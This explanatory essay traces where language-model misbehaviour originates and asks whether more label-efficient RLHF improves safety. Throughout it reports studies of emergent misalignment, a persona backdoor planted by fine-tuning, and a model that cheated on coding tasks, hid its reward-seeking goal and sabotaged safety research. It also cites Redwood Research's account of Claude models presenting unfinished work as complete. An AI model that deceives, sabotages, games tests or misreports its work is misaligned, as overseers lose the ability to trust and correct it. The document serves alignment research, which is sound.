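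In an interview with Qureshi (2026) for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, Owain Evans, who took part in the study, explains emergent misalignment in terms of characters. An assistant that is honest about everything but sabotages Python code would be a very odd character, and the pre-training text contains hardly any like it. A generally malicious character fits the bad code just as well and is more probable to begin with, so training moves the model toward it. When most of the data are good, the model learns to play the malicious character only in contexts that resemble the bad examples.

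One of Evans's experiments shows that the content of a behaviour and the tendency to produce it can come from different training stages. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless biographical answers that fit Adolf Hitler, such as a liking for Wagner, mixed with about 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions asked for the same unusual answer format. When later questions asked for this format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time and could express his political views. The researchers left politics out of the 90 answers, so the views must have come from earlier training, mostly pre-training. But the model answered as Hitler only because of the fine-tuning.

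Misalignment can also begin in reinforcement learning and survive RLHF. Evans describes a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained in a realistic setting, where it learned to cheat on programming tasks and then became misaligned more broadly. When a user asked about its goals, it reasoned that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible and that people would not like this, then told the user that its goal was to be a helpful, harmless assistant. When the researchers had it help with safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the team still found misalignment in certain contexts after RLHF.

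The model's reply about its goals is a very clear case of deliberate bad behaviour, because the model had written down the answer it withheld. The work is therefore strong evidence that RLHF can fail to remove serious misalignment. It is much weaker evidence about pre-training, since the model learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Pre-training may have contributed the deceptive character, but ordinary text prediction had not led the model to act as that character.

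How much of a behaviour survives may also depend on how consistently the model shows it. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained various kinds of bad behaviour into open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then trained the models to give similar outputs to related prompts. This second step generally reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment but increased flattery, which fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. Africa and Mani suggest that such training suppresses behaviour that varies with small changes to the prompt and reinforces behaviour that is stable. RLHF has a different objective, so it may not have the same effect.

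### Misbehaviour that reinforcement learning teaches

Much of the misbehaviour of recent models may have little to do with pre-training. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that when a researcher there gave Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 long and difficult tasks, they often left work unfinished, presented it as complete and did not mention problems. On some kinds of task, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time.

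In one case, the researcher asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program handled simultaneous tasks. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they checked had changed. In its summary, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When the researcher asked whether it had made the requested change, it said it had not.

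The researcher later added a check that let the model finish only after writing that it had thoroughly completed the task. The model sometimes wrote this when it wasn't true.

At least some of this behaviour seems deliberate, because the model answered a direct question correctly but gave a misleading answer in its summary, much like the model with two figures for the poverty rate. However, the Redwood Research researcher had not seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way, and attributed most of the behaviour to habits and motivated reasoning. Some cases may just reflect a lack of ability.

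Redwood Research thinks the main cause is poor grading during reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to check. A grader that can't detect missing work will score a confident report above one that admits the gaps, so training will make confident reports more common. Several observations support this explanation. The models tended to skip the parts of a task where failure was likely and success was hard to verify. They also seemed to avoid running tests that might expose a fault. Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before it reached the limit on how much text it could process, and it may have failed tasks in training by exceeding that limit. Human authors have no such limit, so the model probably didn't learn this habit from their writing.

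The rest of the behaviour is less distinctive, because people also exaggerate what they have done and leave awkward details out of their reports. The pre-training text must therefore contain many examples. The post is based mainly on one person's experience with unusually difficult tasks, and its account of the models' training is partly guesswork. It gives about a 70% chance that the particular problems it describes will greatly diminish within a year.

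Still, reinforcement learning probably explains this pattern better, because overselling was worst where the grading would have been weakest. There is no particular reason why a tendency left over from human writing would vary with the quality of the grading. Evans, who thinks that most sophisticated behaviour in models comes from the characters they play, also makes a partial exception for reward hacking, which may indicate a motivation to earn reward that the assistant character has not fully absorbed.

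### Preferences that strengthen existing behaviour

RLHF can also make an existing behaviour more common. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, showed how this can happen when bad behaviour appears in well-written answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to give two kinds of answer when a prompt contained "can you". About half the answers were good but contained the word "AI", and the others were worse and without it.

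GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each prompt for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best with the worst. Only the preferred answer contained "AI" in 41% of pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.1%. When people labelled the answers, the figures were 36% and 1%.

A preference label records which answer won but not why, so the reward model learned to reward the word "AI" itself. When two answers had otherwise similar content, it scored the one with "AI" higher 77% of the time, although GPT-4.1, the judge whose labels it was trained on, preferred the one without it 79% of the time.

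PPO and DPO raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19% to about 100%. Best-of-N selection raised it from 20% to 60% when choosing among 16 answers. Best-of-N selection also increased nine other biases, each in a separate model, including sexism, promotion of Coca-Cola and statements about the model's own survival.

The effect did not depend on a trigger. In a version where the same link between quality and bias applied to every prompt, 45.4% of single answers contained the word. If best-of-N always chose an answer with "AI" when there was one, the rate would be

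$$1 - (1 - 0.454)^4 \approx 91\%$$

for four answers. The measured rate was 82%, rising to 97% for sixteen.

The word "AI" became more common only when the answers containing it were better than those without it. Even when they were only slightly better, best-of-16 raised the word's rate from 11% to 33%. Scoring the answers with other reward models, four of which penalised the word, did not solve the problem, because the answers containing it really were better.

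The methods that limited the bias also limited the gain in quality. Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features kept the bias rate at or below 59% and 67%, but judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's only 64% and 70% of the time. With a third design, judges preferred the new answers more than 90% of the time, but so many answers contained "AI" that the bias rate reached 100%. Collecting new preference data from the improved model and retraining held the bias down by the fifth round, but quality also rose more slowly.

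Despite its name, "alignment tampering" can happen whenever a model writes better when it shows the bias, even if the model does not know that it is in training. For example, if the more fluent writers in the pre-training text also exaggerated more, raters who reward fluency would strengthen the exaggeration, even if they disliked it. However, Hahm and colleagues created their link between quality and bias by fine-tuning, and they say it is an open question whether such links arise in normal training.

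### Telling the origins apart

These three origins would leave different traces if developers measured the same behaviour throughout training.

| Origin of the behaviour | Base model | Later checkpoints | Finished model, if the early text had lacked the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left over from pre-training | Common | The rate falls, then levels off | Much less of it |
| Present earlier, strengthened by RLHF | Rare | The rate rises | Less of it, or a later rise |
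| Learned in post-training | Absent | It appears once it earns reward | Little change |

A behaviour that is absent from the base model is hard to tell apart from one that is merely rare. If a base model behaves badly in one answer out of 1,000, a test with 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of finding no examples. It takes about 3,000 answers to bring that chance down to 5%. This matters because RLHF can turn a very rare behaviour into a common one. If the reward model scores the bad answer 3.5 points higher and $\beta$ is 0.5, the reweighting formula multiplies its odds by $e^7$, or about 1,100:

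$$\frac{1}{999} \times e^{7} \approx 1.1$$

so a rate of 0.1% becomes 52%. A researcher who had tested only a few hundred answers from the base model could easily conclude that RLHF had invented the behaviour.

Some behaviour also can't be measured in a base model. Tice and colleagues could give their base models questions with two options, but a base model can't carry out a long programming project, so researchers can't test whether it would oversell its work on one. They could ask it to continue another worker's progress report, but this would test how it predicts people will write rather than how it would behave as an assistant.

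Checkpoints from post-training avoid part of this problem, because the model can already follow instructions. With only three measurements, Li and colleagues found that most of the rise in stereotyping happened during supervised fine-tuning and most of the rise in privacy leaks happened during PPO or DPO. For overselling, the most useful comparison would be between checkpoints from just before and just after a model starts training on tasks that are hard to check.

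Published rates of bad behaviour usually describe only the finished model. For example, Redwood Research cites a finding that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks despite clear instructions not to. This is evidence that the model cheats after training, but researchers would have to run the same test on earlier checkpoints to learn when the cheating began.

Researchers can also try to trace a behaviour to individual training examples. An influence function estimates how the loss on a test example $z'$ would change if a training example $z$ counted for slightly more:

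$$I(z, z') = -\nabla L(z')^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

The two gradients show how each example would change the model's weights, and the matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. A negative result means that giving $z$ more weight in training would make the model better at predicting $z'$. If $z'$ is an example of bad behaviour, $z$ probably encouraged that behaviour.

The exact calculation takes too much compute for large models, so Li and colleagues used an approximation. They checked it on training examples that looked harmful to a human reader, and the results mostly matched their expectations. In one example, the question was whether blonde people are dumb, and the preferred answer included the claim that some stereotypes are well-founded.

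However, they applied the method only to fine-tuning data, so it can show which of those examples mattered most, but not whether pre-training mattered more. Retraining on altered text from early in training, as OpenAI and Tice et al. did, gives a more direct answer, but it is expensive and researchers must know which text to change.

The prompts that bring out a behaviour may be an easier clue to where it came from. In the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, the Python format pointed to the insecure code, and the fishing trip pointed to the poisonous recipes. Hahm and colleagues looked for prompts whose answers fell into two groups with different rewards. The most common two-word phrase in those prompts was "can you", the trigger in their experiment. Their method has a false positive rate of 56%, which is still too high for practical use.

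Such clues can mislead, because a model may respond to the wording of a prompt more than its meaning. Dubiński and colleagues trained some of the Hitler models with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Afterwards, telling these models never to adopt unexpected characters could also make them identify as Hitler.

With that caution, a similar test could help explain why models oversell their work. If the habit comes from reinforcement learning, it should be strongest when a prompt resembles a training task. If it comes from human writing, it should be about as common in tasks unlike those used in training, such as writing a builder's progress report for a client.

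## Why needing fewer labels might make models safer

A developer who finds that a model oversells its work has to pay people from a limited budget to judge the model's reports. According to step 4 of the argument, RLHF that learns more from each human label would make the model safer. That depends on what the method saves, because people use "sample efficiency" for several kinds of saving.

### Three kinds of saving

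An RLHF method can need fewer human labels in total, fewer model outputs for the reward model to score, or fewer labels to remove one particular bad behaviour. Only the last of these supports the argument that needing fewer labels might make models safer, because a developer can cut total labels or scored outputs without making the model any more honest.

Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments show the difference between labels and scored outputs. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 human comparisons, while the reward model scored the rest of its practice. A better training algorithm could have shortened the practice without reducing the number of comparisons needed. It could also have caused trouble, because a model that learns more from each score finds the reward model's mistakes sooner.

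A saving in total labels can also be misleading. Suppose a new method reaches the same average rating with 50,000 comparisons instead of 100,000, and one comparison in 1,000 involves a dishonest press statement. The training data would then contain 50 such comparisons instead of 100. The average rating depends almost entirely on everyday requests, so it would hardly change if the model lied in press statements more often.

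For a particular behaviour, a rough estimate of the labels needed is

$$N = \frac{k}{f}$$

where $k$ is the number of informative comparisons the reward model needs, and $f$ is the share of comparisons in which one answer shows the behaviour and the other doesn't. If $k$ is 200 and $f$ is 0.1%, the developer needs 200,000 labels. A method that learns twice as much from each comparison halves this to 100,000. Choosing prompts that bring out the behaviour in one comparison out of ten cuts it to 2,000.

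This may be why a few hundred examples had such large effects in two experiments described earlier. Qi and colleagues used 256 examples to teach a model to break off harmful answers, and Baines and colleagues overturned a midtrained motive with 164. Both used supervised fine-tuning, so the numbers may not carry over to training on human comparisons. Both groups also knew which behaviour they wanted to change, whereas a developer who hasn't noticed a behaviour can't choose prompts that bring it out.

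### What a million dollars buys

The main safety argument for sample efficiency is that needing fewer labels lets developers buy better ones. With $1 million, a developer can buy a million labels at $1 each or 5,000 at $200 each. One dollar pays for a quick glance at two answers, while $200 could pay an expert to spend an hour or more checking the claims in both and writing down what is wrong with them. If a few thousand labels are enough for training, the best available people can do all the judging.

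Better labels matter because extra labels can't make up for inaccurate ones in ordinary reward-model training. If raters favour the good answer in a share $a$ of comparisons, a reward model with plenty of data learns to score it higher by $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$. Putting this into the reweighting formula gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{bad})}{\pi^*(\text{good})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{bad})}{\pi_0(\text{good})} \times \left(\frac{1-a}{a}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

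This formula does not include the number of labels. More labels make the reward model's estimate of the lead more precise, but the lead itself depends on the raters' accuracy. The following figures again assume that the model gives bad answers 10% of the time before RLHF and that $\beta$ is 0.5.

| Labels that favour the good answer | Reward lead of the good answer | Bad answers at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
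| 95% | 2.94 | 0.03% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 4.7% |
| 50% | 0 | 10% |
| 40% | −0.41 | 20% |

However, a developer can also improve cheap labels by having many people vote on the same pair. If $n$ raters make independent judgments, the chance that the majority is right is

$$\sum_{j > n/2} \binom{n}{j} a^j (1-a)^{n-j}$$

If 199 raters are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right about 99.8% of the time. At $1 each, they cost slightly less than one expert and are more accurate than an expert who is right 95% of the time. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, the majority vote costs the same but is right about 0.2% of the time.

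Expensive labels are worth the money mainly when ordinary raters tend to make the same mistake. Deliberate bad behaviour is likely to cause such shared mistakes, because a successful lie misleads most of the people who read it. A careless arithmetic error is less likely to, because some raters will notice it and the rest will probably choose roughly at random.

A drawback of buying fewer labels is that they are more likely to miss rare behaviours. If a behaviour appears in one comparison out of 10,000, a million randomly chosen comparisons will contain about 100 examples, while 5,000 have a 61% chance of containing none. A small expert team therefore needs someone to find revealing cases for it to judge. It would be sensible to spend part of the money on a red team, people who search for prompts that make the model misbehave.

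Needing fewer labels also affects which other alignment research is worth doing. Inverse reinforcement learning, for instance, infers what people want from what they do. It is appealing largely because it needs little explicit feedback, but its conclusions can be less reliable than asking people which outcome they prefer. If a model needs few enough labels that asking is practical, that advantage largely disappears. Other proposals become practical only if a model can learn from a modest number of time-consuming judgments. In debate, for example, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. A judge who has to read a long debate will produce far fewer labels in a day than someone who compares two short answers.

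### Reward models that training can exploit

A reward model can be accurate on most answers and still give some bad ones very high scores. Policy training tends to find those answers because it makes high-scoring answers more common. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* describes a model at OpenAI that was rewarded for positive sentiment. Training converged on wedding parties as the most positive subject, and the model then responded to every prompt by describing one.

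Good average performance doesn't rule out such weaknesses. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, report that an automated search found a simple strategy that consistently beats superhuman Go programs. Most plans for aligning an AI system rely on helper systems, such as reward models, to steer it. Drawing on results of this kind, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (March 2023) argues that many of these plans will fail if the main system can exploit its helpers.

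Alignment researchers disagreed that year about whether exploitable reward models were dangerous or just made RLHF need more labels. Optimists pointed out that developers can collect labels during training as well as before it. When the model begins writing about weddings, people rate the new answers poorly, and the developer retrains the reward model on those ratings. The model may then exploit another flaw, which people correct in the same way. The reward model therefore only has to be right about answers close to those the model currently gives. A KL penalty also helps by limiting how far the model can move between corrections.

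On this view, the harm from a weak reward model is that people have to correct it more often. Optimists thought current methods needed few enough labels to make these corrections manageable, and that larger models would need fewer still. They also expected developers to fix the problem for commercial reasons, because few customers would want a chatbot that turns every conversation to weddings.

Pessimists accepted much of this description of ordinary RLHF but doubted that there would be enough labels. Tuned models were clearly better than their base models, but imitating internet text is a low standard, and nobody knew how much better the tuned models would have been with unlimited careful feedback. The number of labels needed might also vary a lot between tasks. If the base model has no good representation of what a task requires, RLHF has to teach it something new. Developers who can't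 afford enough human judgments for that may train on a cheaper, less accurate measure of success. Redwood Research's account of overselling, written three years later, fits this worry well, because the problem was worst on tasks where the grading was probably weakest.

The pessimists' other concern was how quickly the number of corrections could grow. Imagine 20 superficial features that can each make a bad answer look good to the reward model, such as a confident tone or an invented citation. If the reward model learns from each correction that one feature does not make an answer good, it needs about 20 corrections. If it learns only about the exact combination of features in the answer it was shown, it may need one correction for every combination:

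$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

At $200 per label, 20 corrections cost $4,000, and a correction for every combination costs about $210 million. The number that real reward models need is presumably between these extremes. In other areas of machine learning, training on deliberately misleading examples has made models more robust but left them open to new attacks, so reward models may need more than a handful of corrections.

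Even if people eventually correct every mistake, the model is rewarded for bad behaviour in the meantime. Optimists expected this to have little lasting effect, while pessimists feared that it might strengthen some part of the network that works against people's wishes, and that later corrections might only train the model to hide its bad behaviour better. In the 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, misalignment that began with cheating on programming tasks partly survived RLHF, which gives the pessimists some support. But the cheating was rewarded because the code tests were flawed, and the same may not happen when a model exploits a reward model trained on human preferences.

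A developer could avoid this risk by collecting more labels. It would train a copy of the model, have people label the copy's answers, and use those labels to correct the reward model. It would then discard the copy and train again from the earlier version, repeating the cycle until people were satisfied. The version it kept would never have earned reward for the mistakes that people caught. Each cycle needs new labels, so the procedure is practical only if a few labels are enough to correct a mistake. In this case, better sample efficiency would directly make training safer.

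### When the base model already behaves badly

Most of this reasoning would apply even if the pre-training text contained no dishonesty. The argument for expert labels depends on how well people can judge answers, and the argument for frequent corrections depends on flaws in reward models. Alignment researchers who favour fewer labels have mostly argued on these grounds, without claiming that RLHF fails to remove deliberate bad behaviour learned in pre-training.

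In one version of the pessimists' case, pre-training gives the model harmful tendencies that a short round of RLHF may not remove. A much longer round might remove them, perhaps one with a tenth as many training steps as pre-training, but it would also give the model more time to exploit the reward model. The developer could strengthen the KL penalty to prevent this, but that would also keep the model closer to its old behaviour. To train for longer without either problem, the developer would have to keep correcting the reward model, which takes many labels unless each one corrects a lot.

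This is the best link between pre-trained behaviour and sample efficiency, but a harmless base model could create the same need. If a developer wants a model to do a job better than anyone whose writing it has read, pre-training can't supply an example of such work, so the model has to learn it through a long period of reinforcement learning, with the same opportunities for exploitation. Pessimists found this more convincing than the possibility of a misaligned base model. It also fits the evidence on overselling better, since that behaviour probably came from reinforcement learning.

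The expectation that larger models will need fewer labels is also less reassuring for bad behaviour learned in pre-training. A larger model probably learns a new task from fewer examples because it already has more of the necessary concepts, but it may not need fewer examples to lose an old behaviour. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier evidence that larger models are more resistant to forgetting their training data, and the commands that Hu and colleagues planted in pre-training survived more often in larger models. This evidence doesn't show how many human labels it would take to remove a behaviour, but it suggests that the labels needed for some old behaviours could rise as models grow, even as the total falls.

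### Raters who cannot tell or prefer the wrong answer

People sometimes can't tell which of two answers is better. They then favour the good answer half the time, and RLHF changes nothing, as the table of label accuracy shows. A more efficient method would also change nothing, but using fewer labels.

If training needs fewer labels, raters can spend more time on each one. They could run the code, check the sources or ask another AI system to point out errors. In the Redwood Research case, a rater who spent an hour with the code would probably have discovered that the program was still using the old functions.

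Extra time helps raters only up to a point, and even unlimited time was not enough in the summary-checking experiment that Casper and colleagues cite. As models take on work beyond the abilities of the best experts, they will give some answers that no rater can judge alone. Letting raters answer "I don't know" would keep guesses out of the data, but it would give the reward model no guidance on the hardest cases. Those cases require better ways of judging answers, which sample efficiency can make affordable but cannot provide.

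It is worse when raters actively prefer a bad answer, because RLHF then trains the model to mislead them. Learning more from each label could speed this up. Lowering $\beta$ also makes the same labels change the model's behaviour more, but it adds no information about what people want.

Consider a base model that imitates three kinds of writer. Experts give true answers and make up 50% of the mixture, careless writers give false answers and make up 45%, and smooth liars make up the remaining 5%. Raters see through the careless writers but find the liars even more convincing than the experts, so the reward model gives careless answers a score of 0, expert answers 1 and smooth lies 2. The reweighting formula then gives these shares:

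| KL penalty | Experts | Careless writers | Smooth liars | All false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 50% | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| $\beta = 1$ | 62% | 21% | 17% | 38% |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 54% | 7% | 40% | 46% |
| $\beta = 0.25$ | 15% | 0.3% | 84% | 85% |

At first, training reduces false answers, because it mostly removes careless ones. With a weaker penalty, the liars come to dominate. A developer who measured only false answers would see them fall from 50% to 38% and might conclude that more training on the same ratings would help. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people or machines optimise for it.

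The smooth liars were already in the base model, so this deliberate bad behaviour begins in pre-training and becomes more common in RLHF. The remedy is to use raters who can recognise the lies. If experts lowered the score for smooth lies to −1 and left the other scores unchanged, the liars' share would fall to about 0.003% with $\beta$ at 0.25. Strong training is very useful when the labels are right, so a developer should improve the labels before strengthening the training.

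### A model that waits for an opportunity

A model might also behave well throughout training and cause serious harm only when it has a good chance of succeeding. Even raters who judged every answer perfectly would see nothing wrong. In the estimate $N = k/f$, the share $f$ would be zero, so no number of labels would be enough. People can correct an ordinary mistake afterwards, but a sufficiently serious act might leave them no chance to.

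Sample efficiency can help only if someone first gets the model to reveal the behaviour. A red team might build a realistic situation in which the model appears to have unsupervised access to a company's servers. If the team finds ten cases of sabotage after months of work, a method that needs 10,000 examples is useless, but one that can learn from ten might work. Needing fewer labels per behaviour would therefore help most with behaviour that is rare and serious.

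This could fail in two ways. The model may recognise that the situation is artificial and behave well, leaving nothing to label. If it does misbehave, training on the ten cases may teach it to avoid sabotage in general or only to recognise that kind of test. The narrower lesson is a serious possibility, because Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment can disappear from ordinary tests and return with a cue. To find out which lesson the model had learned, the developer would need test situations that it had not seen in training.

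### Faster progress in capabilities

Cheaper human feedback also makes AI systems more useful, which attracts customers and investment. That could bring dangerous capabilities sooner and leave less time for safety research. Partly for this reason, some alignment researchers accept that needing fewer labels would help with safety but don't recommend funding work towards it. They would rather support better ways of judging difficult answers or searching for failures.

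Those alternatives may not avoid the problem. A method that helps people judge difficult work also lets developers train models to do difficult work, and a red team that stops a chatbot from offending customers makes the chatbot easier to sell. If usefulness alone counted against a line of research, it would count against most practical work on alignment. The objection is stronger when two projects would improve safety equally and one would speed up capabilities more.

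Another reply is that companies will improve sample efficiency anyway, because labels are expensive and better products earn money. A few safety researchers would then make little difference to the pace of progress, but they would also add little to safety if companies were about to develop the same methods. This reply works best for research that companies have less reason to do, such as removing a rare kind of deception that customers seldom notice.

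Better feedback could also let a developer use a less capable model for the same job. Suppose the job requires a performance of 60 on some scale. If one training method brings out 60% of a model's underlying ability, the developer needs a model with an ability of 100. With a method that brings out 75%, an ability of 80 is enough. A model that turned against its developer could do less damage with an ability of 80 than with 100, particularly if it could use abilities that training had not brought out. The benefit depends on the developer settling for a performance of 60. A developer in a commercial race would probably apply the better method to its most capable model and get a performance of 75.

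## Methods that get more from each human label

The first large reduction in human labelling came from training a reward model to predict raters' judgments. In 2017, learning an Atari game by reinforcement took thousands of hours of play, far too many to pay people to score. Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model on human comparisons of short clips, which cut the human feedback needed by a factor of roughly 1,000. With 700 comparisons per task, their simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, and the results were more mixed.

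"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) predicted little benefit from reducing the number of labels further, because labelling already cost about as much as computing. About 5,000 labels cost $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing for a training run cost about $25. But each label took only three to five seconds, while an expert may need an hour to check a long report from a language model. Researchers have since tried to choose more carefully what people label, collect more from each rater than a simple choice, let AI systems do some of the judging, and build reward models that learn more from the same data.

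### Choosing which answers to label

In ordinary RLHF, the model writes two answers at random and a rater picks one. Many of these comparisons provide almost no information. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute et al., 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. Two of the model's answers were "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." These mean the same thing, so a rater's choice between them doesn't show which sentiment is right, as a choice between "positive" and "Neutral" would.

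A single reward model can't reliably distinguish these cases, because it might give each answer a 50% chance of winning in both. Researchers therefore train several small reward models on the same labels and measure how much their predictions differ. If model $m$ out of $M$ predicts that the first answer will win with probability $p_m$, and $\bar p$ is the average prediction, the disagreement is

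$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m - \bar p)^2$$

When every model predicts 50%, the disagreement is zero and the answers are probably equally good. The average is also 50% when half the models predict 90% and the other half 10%, but the disagreement is then 0.16, and a label will show which half is closer to the truth.

Christiano and colleagues already chose clips this way, using three reward models, but in some tasks it made the results worse. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, had much more success with a method called double Thompson sampling. It works as follows for each prompt:

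1. The language model writes 100 answers.
2. The algorithm picks one of ten small reward models at random and takes the answer that this model scores highest.
3. It keeps picking reward models at random until one prefers a different answer. After 30 failed attempts, it takes any other answer.
4. A rater compares the two answers, and the reward models learn from the result.

The method chooses two answers that each have some chance of being the best available, so raters spend their effort on close comparisons between good answers. With about 3,000 labels, it reached the quality that random pairs reached with 30,000. Choosing the pair with the greatest disagreement worked very well early on but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept gathering information about clearly poor answers.

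Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, report the largest saving so far. They returned to choosing the pair of answers on which the reward models disagreed most, now with 100 small reward models and 16 answers per prompt, and updated both the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters matched standard RLHF with 200,000. They project that a million comparisons would match a billion used in the standard way, but this is much less certain than the tenfold saving because it extends the standard method's curve to 5,000 times as many labels as they tested.

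In these two experiments, a larger reward model trained on real human judgments supplied the labels instead of people. In the 2024 study, that model agreed with people about 75% of the time. Real raters may tire, misread an answer or share a prejudice that the simulated rater lacks. When Christiano and colleagues compared real and simulated labels on robot tasks, the real ones ranged from half as efficient to equally efficient, except on one task where people did better.

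Other selection rules have also saved labels. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) favours pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, and it matched or beat fixed datasets with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a mathematical guarantee on how many labels a selection rule needs for a particular problem. One motive for that work is medical assistance, where each label may require an expert.

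### Looking beyond the model's usual answers

Selection rules can only choose among answers the model actually writes. This is a problem if the model almost never writes the best answer. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that online DPO, which repeatedly collects comparisons of the current model's answers and retrains on them, can then fail for a very long time. For some starting models, it has a fixed chance of still falling well short after

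$$\frac{1}{2}\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds, where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. That is about 260 rounds when $\beta$ is 0.02 and 134,000 when it is 0.01.

Their algorithm, XPO, has a rater compare one answer from the current model with one from the original model. It then trains on all the comparisons so far, using the DPO loss plus a term

$$\alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i)$$

where $\tilde y_i$ are the original model's answers and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the model should explore. Training minimises this sum, so it makes the original model's answers less likely and leaves more probability for unfamiliar ones. The DPO loss counteracts this for answers that raters preferred. In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched other versions of DPO with significantly less preference data.

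The extra term that pushes a model away from its original answers does not specifically target bad behaviour from pre-training. It applies to honest and dishonest answers alike, and only the raters' choices distinguish them. Exploration should help most when the model rarely answers a question honestly. If the model lies in one answer out of 100, raters already have plenty of honest answers to prefer, and the difficulty is finding the lies.

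The theoretical guarantee for XPO doesn't help much with rare lies either. It concerns average reward, and the number of labels it requires grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable shortfall in that average. If a lie reduces an answer's reward by 2 points and appears in one answer out of 10,000, it lowers the average by only 0.0002. Tightening the guarantee from a shortfall of 0.02 to 0.0002 takes 10,000 times as many labels. Real training may do far better than this worst case, but it can also reach a good average reward without making the lie any rarer.

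### Written criticism

A comparison between two answers gives at most one bit of information, and mistakes reduce it further. If both answers are equally likely to be better and the rater is right with probability $a$, the label gives

$$1 + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

bits, or about 0.28 when the rater is right 80% of the time. A sentence of criticism can contain much more. It can also give the reason for a choice, which was missing from the labels that taught Hahm and colleagues' reward model to favour the word "AI".

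Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues developed a method for learning from such criticism in 2022. FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety institute, summarises it on its *Alignment* research page. The model writes an answer and a person criticises it in words. The model then reads both and writes many revisions. The algorithm keeps the revision most similar to the criticism, and fine-tuning makes the model more likely to give that revision as its first answer. The programmer whose model had left the old functions in use might write, "The program still calls the old functions, and your summary should say so."

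According to FAR.AI's *2023 Alignment Research Updates* (2023), about 100 samples of human feedback were enough to fine-tune a model to summarise. A later version, which learned from comparisons as well as written criticism, reached human-level summarisation. Writing a useful criticism takes longer than choosing between two answers, so a fair measure of the effort saved would count raters' hours rather than samples.

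This work measured the quality of summaries, so it is unclear how well the method would remove an old habit. Fine-tuning on revisions makes good answers more likely but doesn't directly penalise bad ones. In tests by Li and colleagues, toxic text fell only once training also used the rejected answers, so written criticism may work better when combined with comparisons. The model must also be able to follow the criticism. A model that knows its report is misleading should find it easy to write an honest one, so this method may work better on deliberate bad behaviour than on mistakes caused by a lack of ability.

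### AI judges with written principles

An AI system can replace some of the raters. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a short list of principles, such as avoiding harmful or deceptive answers. The training then has two stages:

1. The model answers prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, criticises each answer in light of a principle and rewrites it. Developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers.
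2. The fine-tuned model writes pairs of answers, and an AI judge chooses the one that better follows a principle. These choices train a reward model, which developers use for reinforcement learning.

People supplied no labels for harmlessness, although the original version still used human comparisons for helpfulness. The researchers evaluated the result mainly by having people compare answers from different models. They did not test whether a particular bad behaviour from pre-training had disappeared.

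A written principle can cover situations that would rarely come up in human comparisons, which helps with rare behaviour. But the judge's mistakes are likely to be systematic, so asking it many times would mostly repeat them. The judge has also learned from much the same internet text as the model it judges, so they may well share some blind spots. In the experiment by Hahm and colleagues, labels from GPT-4.1 favoured answers containing the word "AI" at least as strongly as human labels did.

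In newer work, *CoAct* (2026) combines human and AI labels in active preference learning. Asghari and colleagues suggest having an AI explain why one answer is better, so that a person only has to check the explanation. This could let experts judge more answers in the same time, but a persuasive explanation of the wrong choice would do harm.

### Getting more from the reward model

Reward models need fewer labels because they reuse what a language model learned in pre-training. Developers usually take that model, remove the part that predicts the next token and add a small network that outputs a score. Dwaracherla and colleagues left the language model's weights unchanged and trained only small networks with two layers of 128 units each. A developer can also train the reward model on existing rankings, such as votes on public question-and-answer sites, before buying any labels. The same reward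 model can also score pre-training text.

Labels become less useful as training changes the model's behaviour, so it also helps to keep collecting new ones. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start of training, one agent learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score, which produced endless rallies. The reward model had learned only part of what winning involves from the early clips, and collecting labels throughout training prevented the problem.

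Asghari and colleagues tested the same idea on language models. Their standard method trained the reward model once, on answers from the original model. A second method collected fresh answers and retrained every 25,600 comparisons, while a third updated both models after every 64. The second and third methods did much better than the standard one. In earlier versions of the third method, performance had collapsed partway through training. The researchers prevented this by adding a small positive number to each answer's training signal, which is otherwise the predicted chance that the answer beats another, minus one half.

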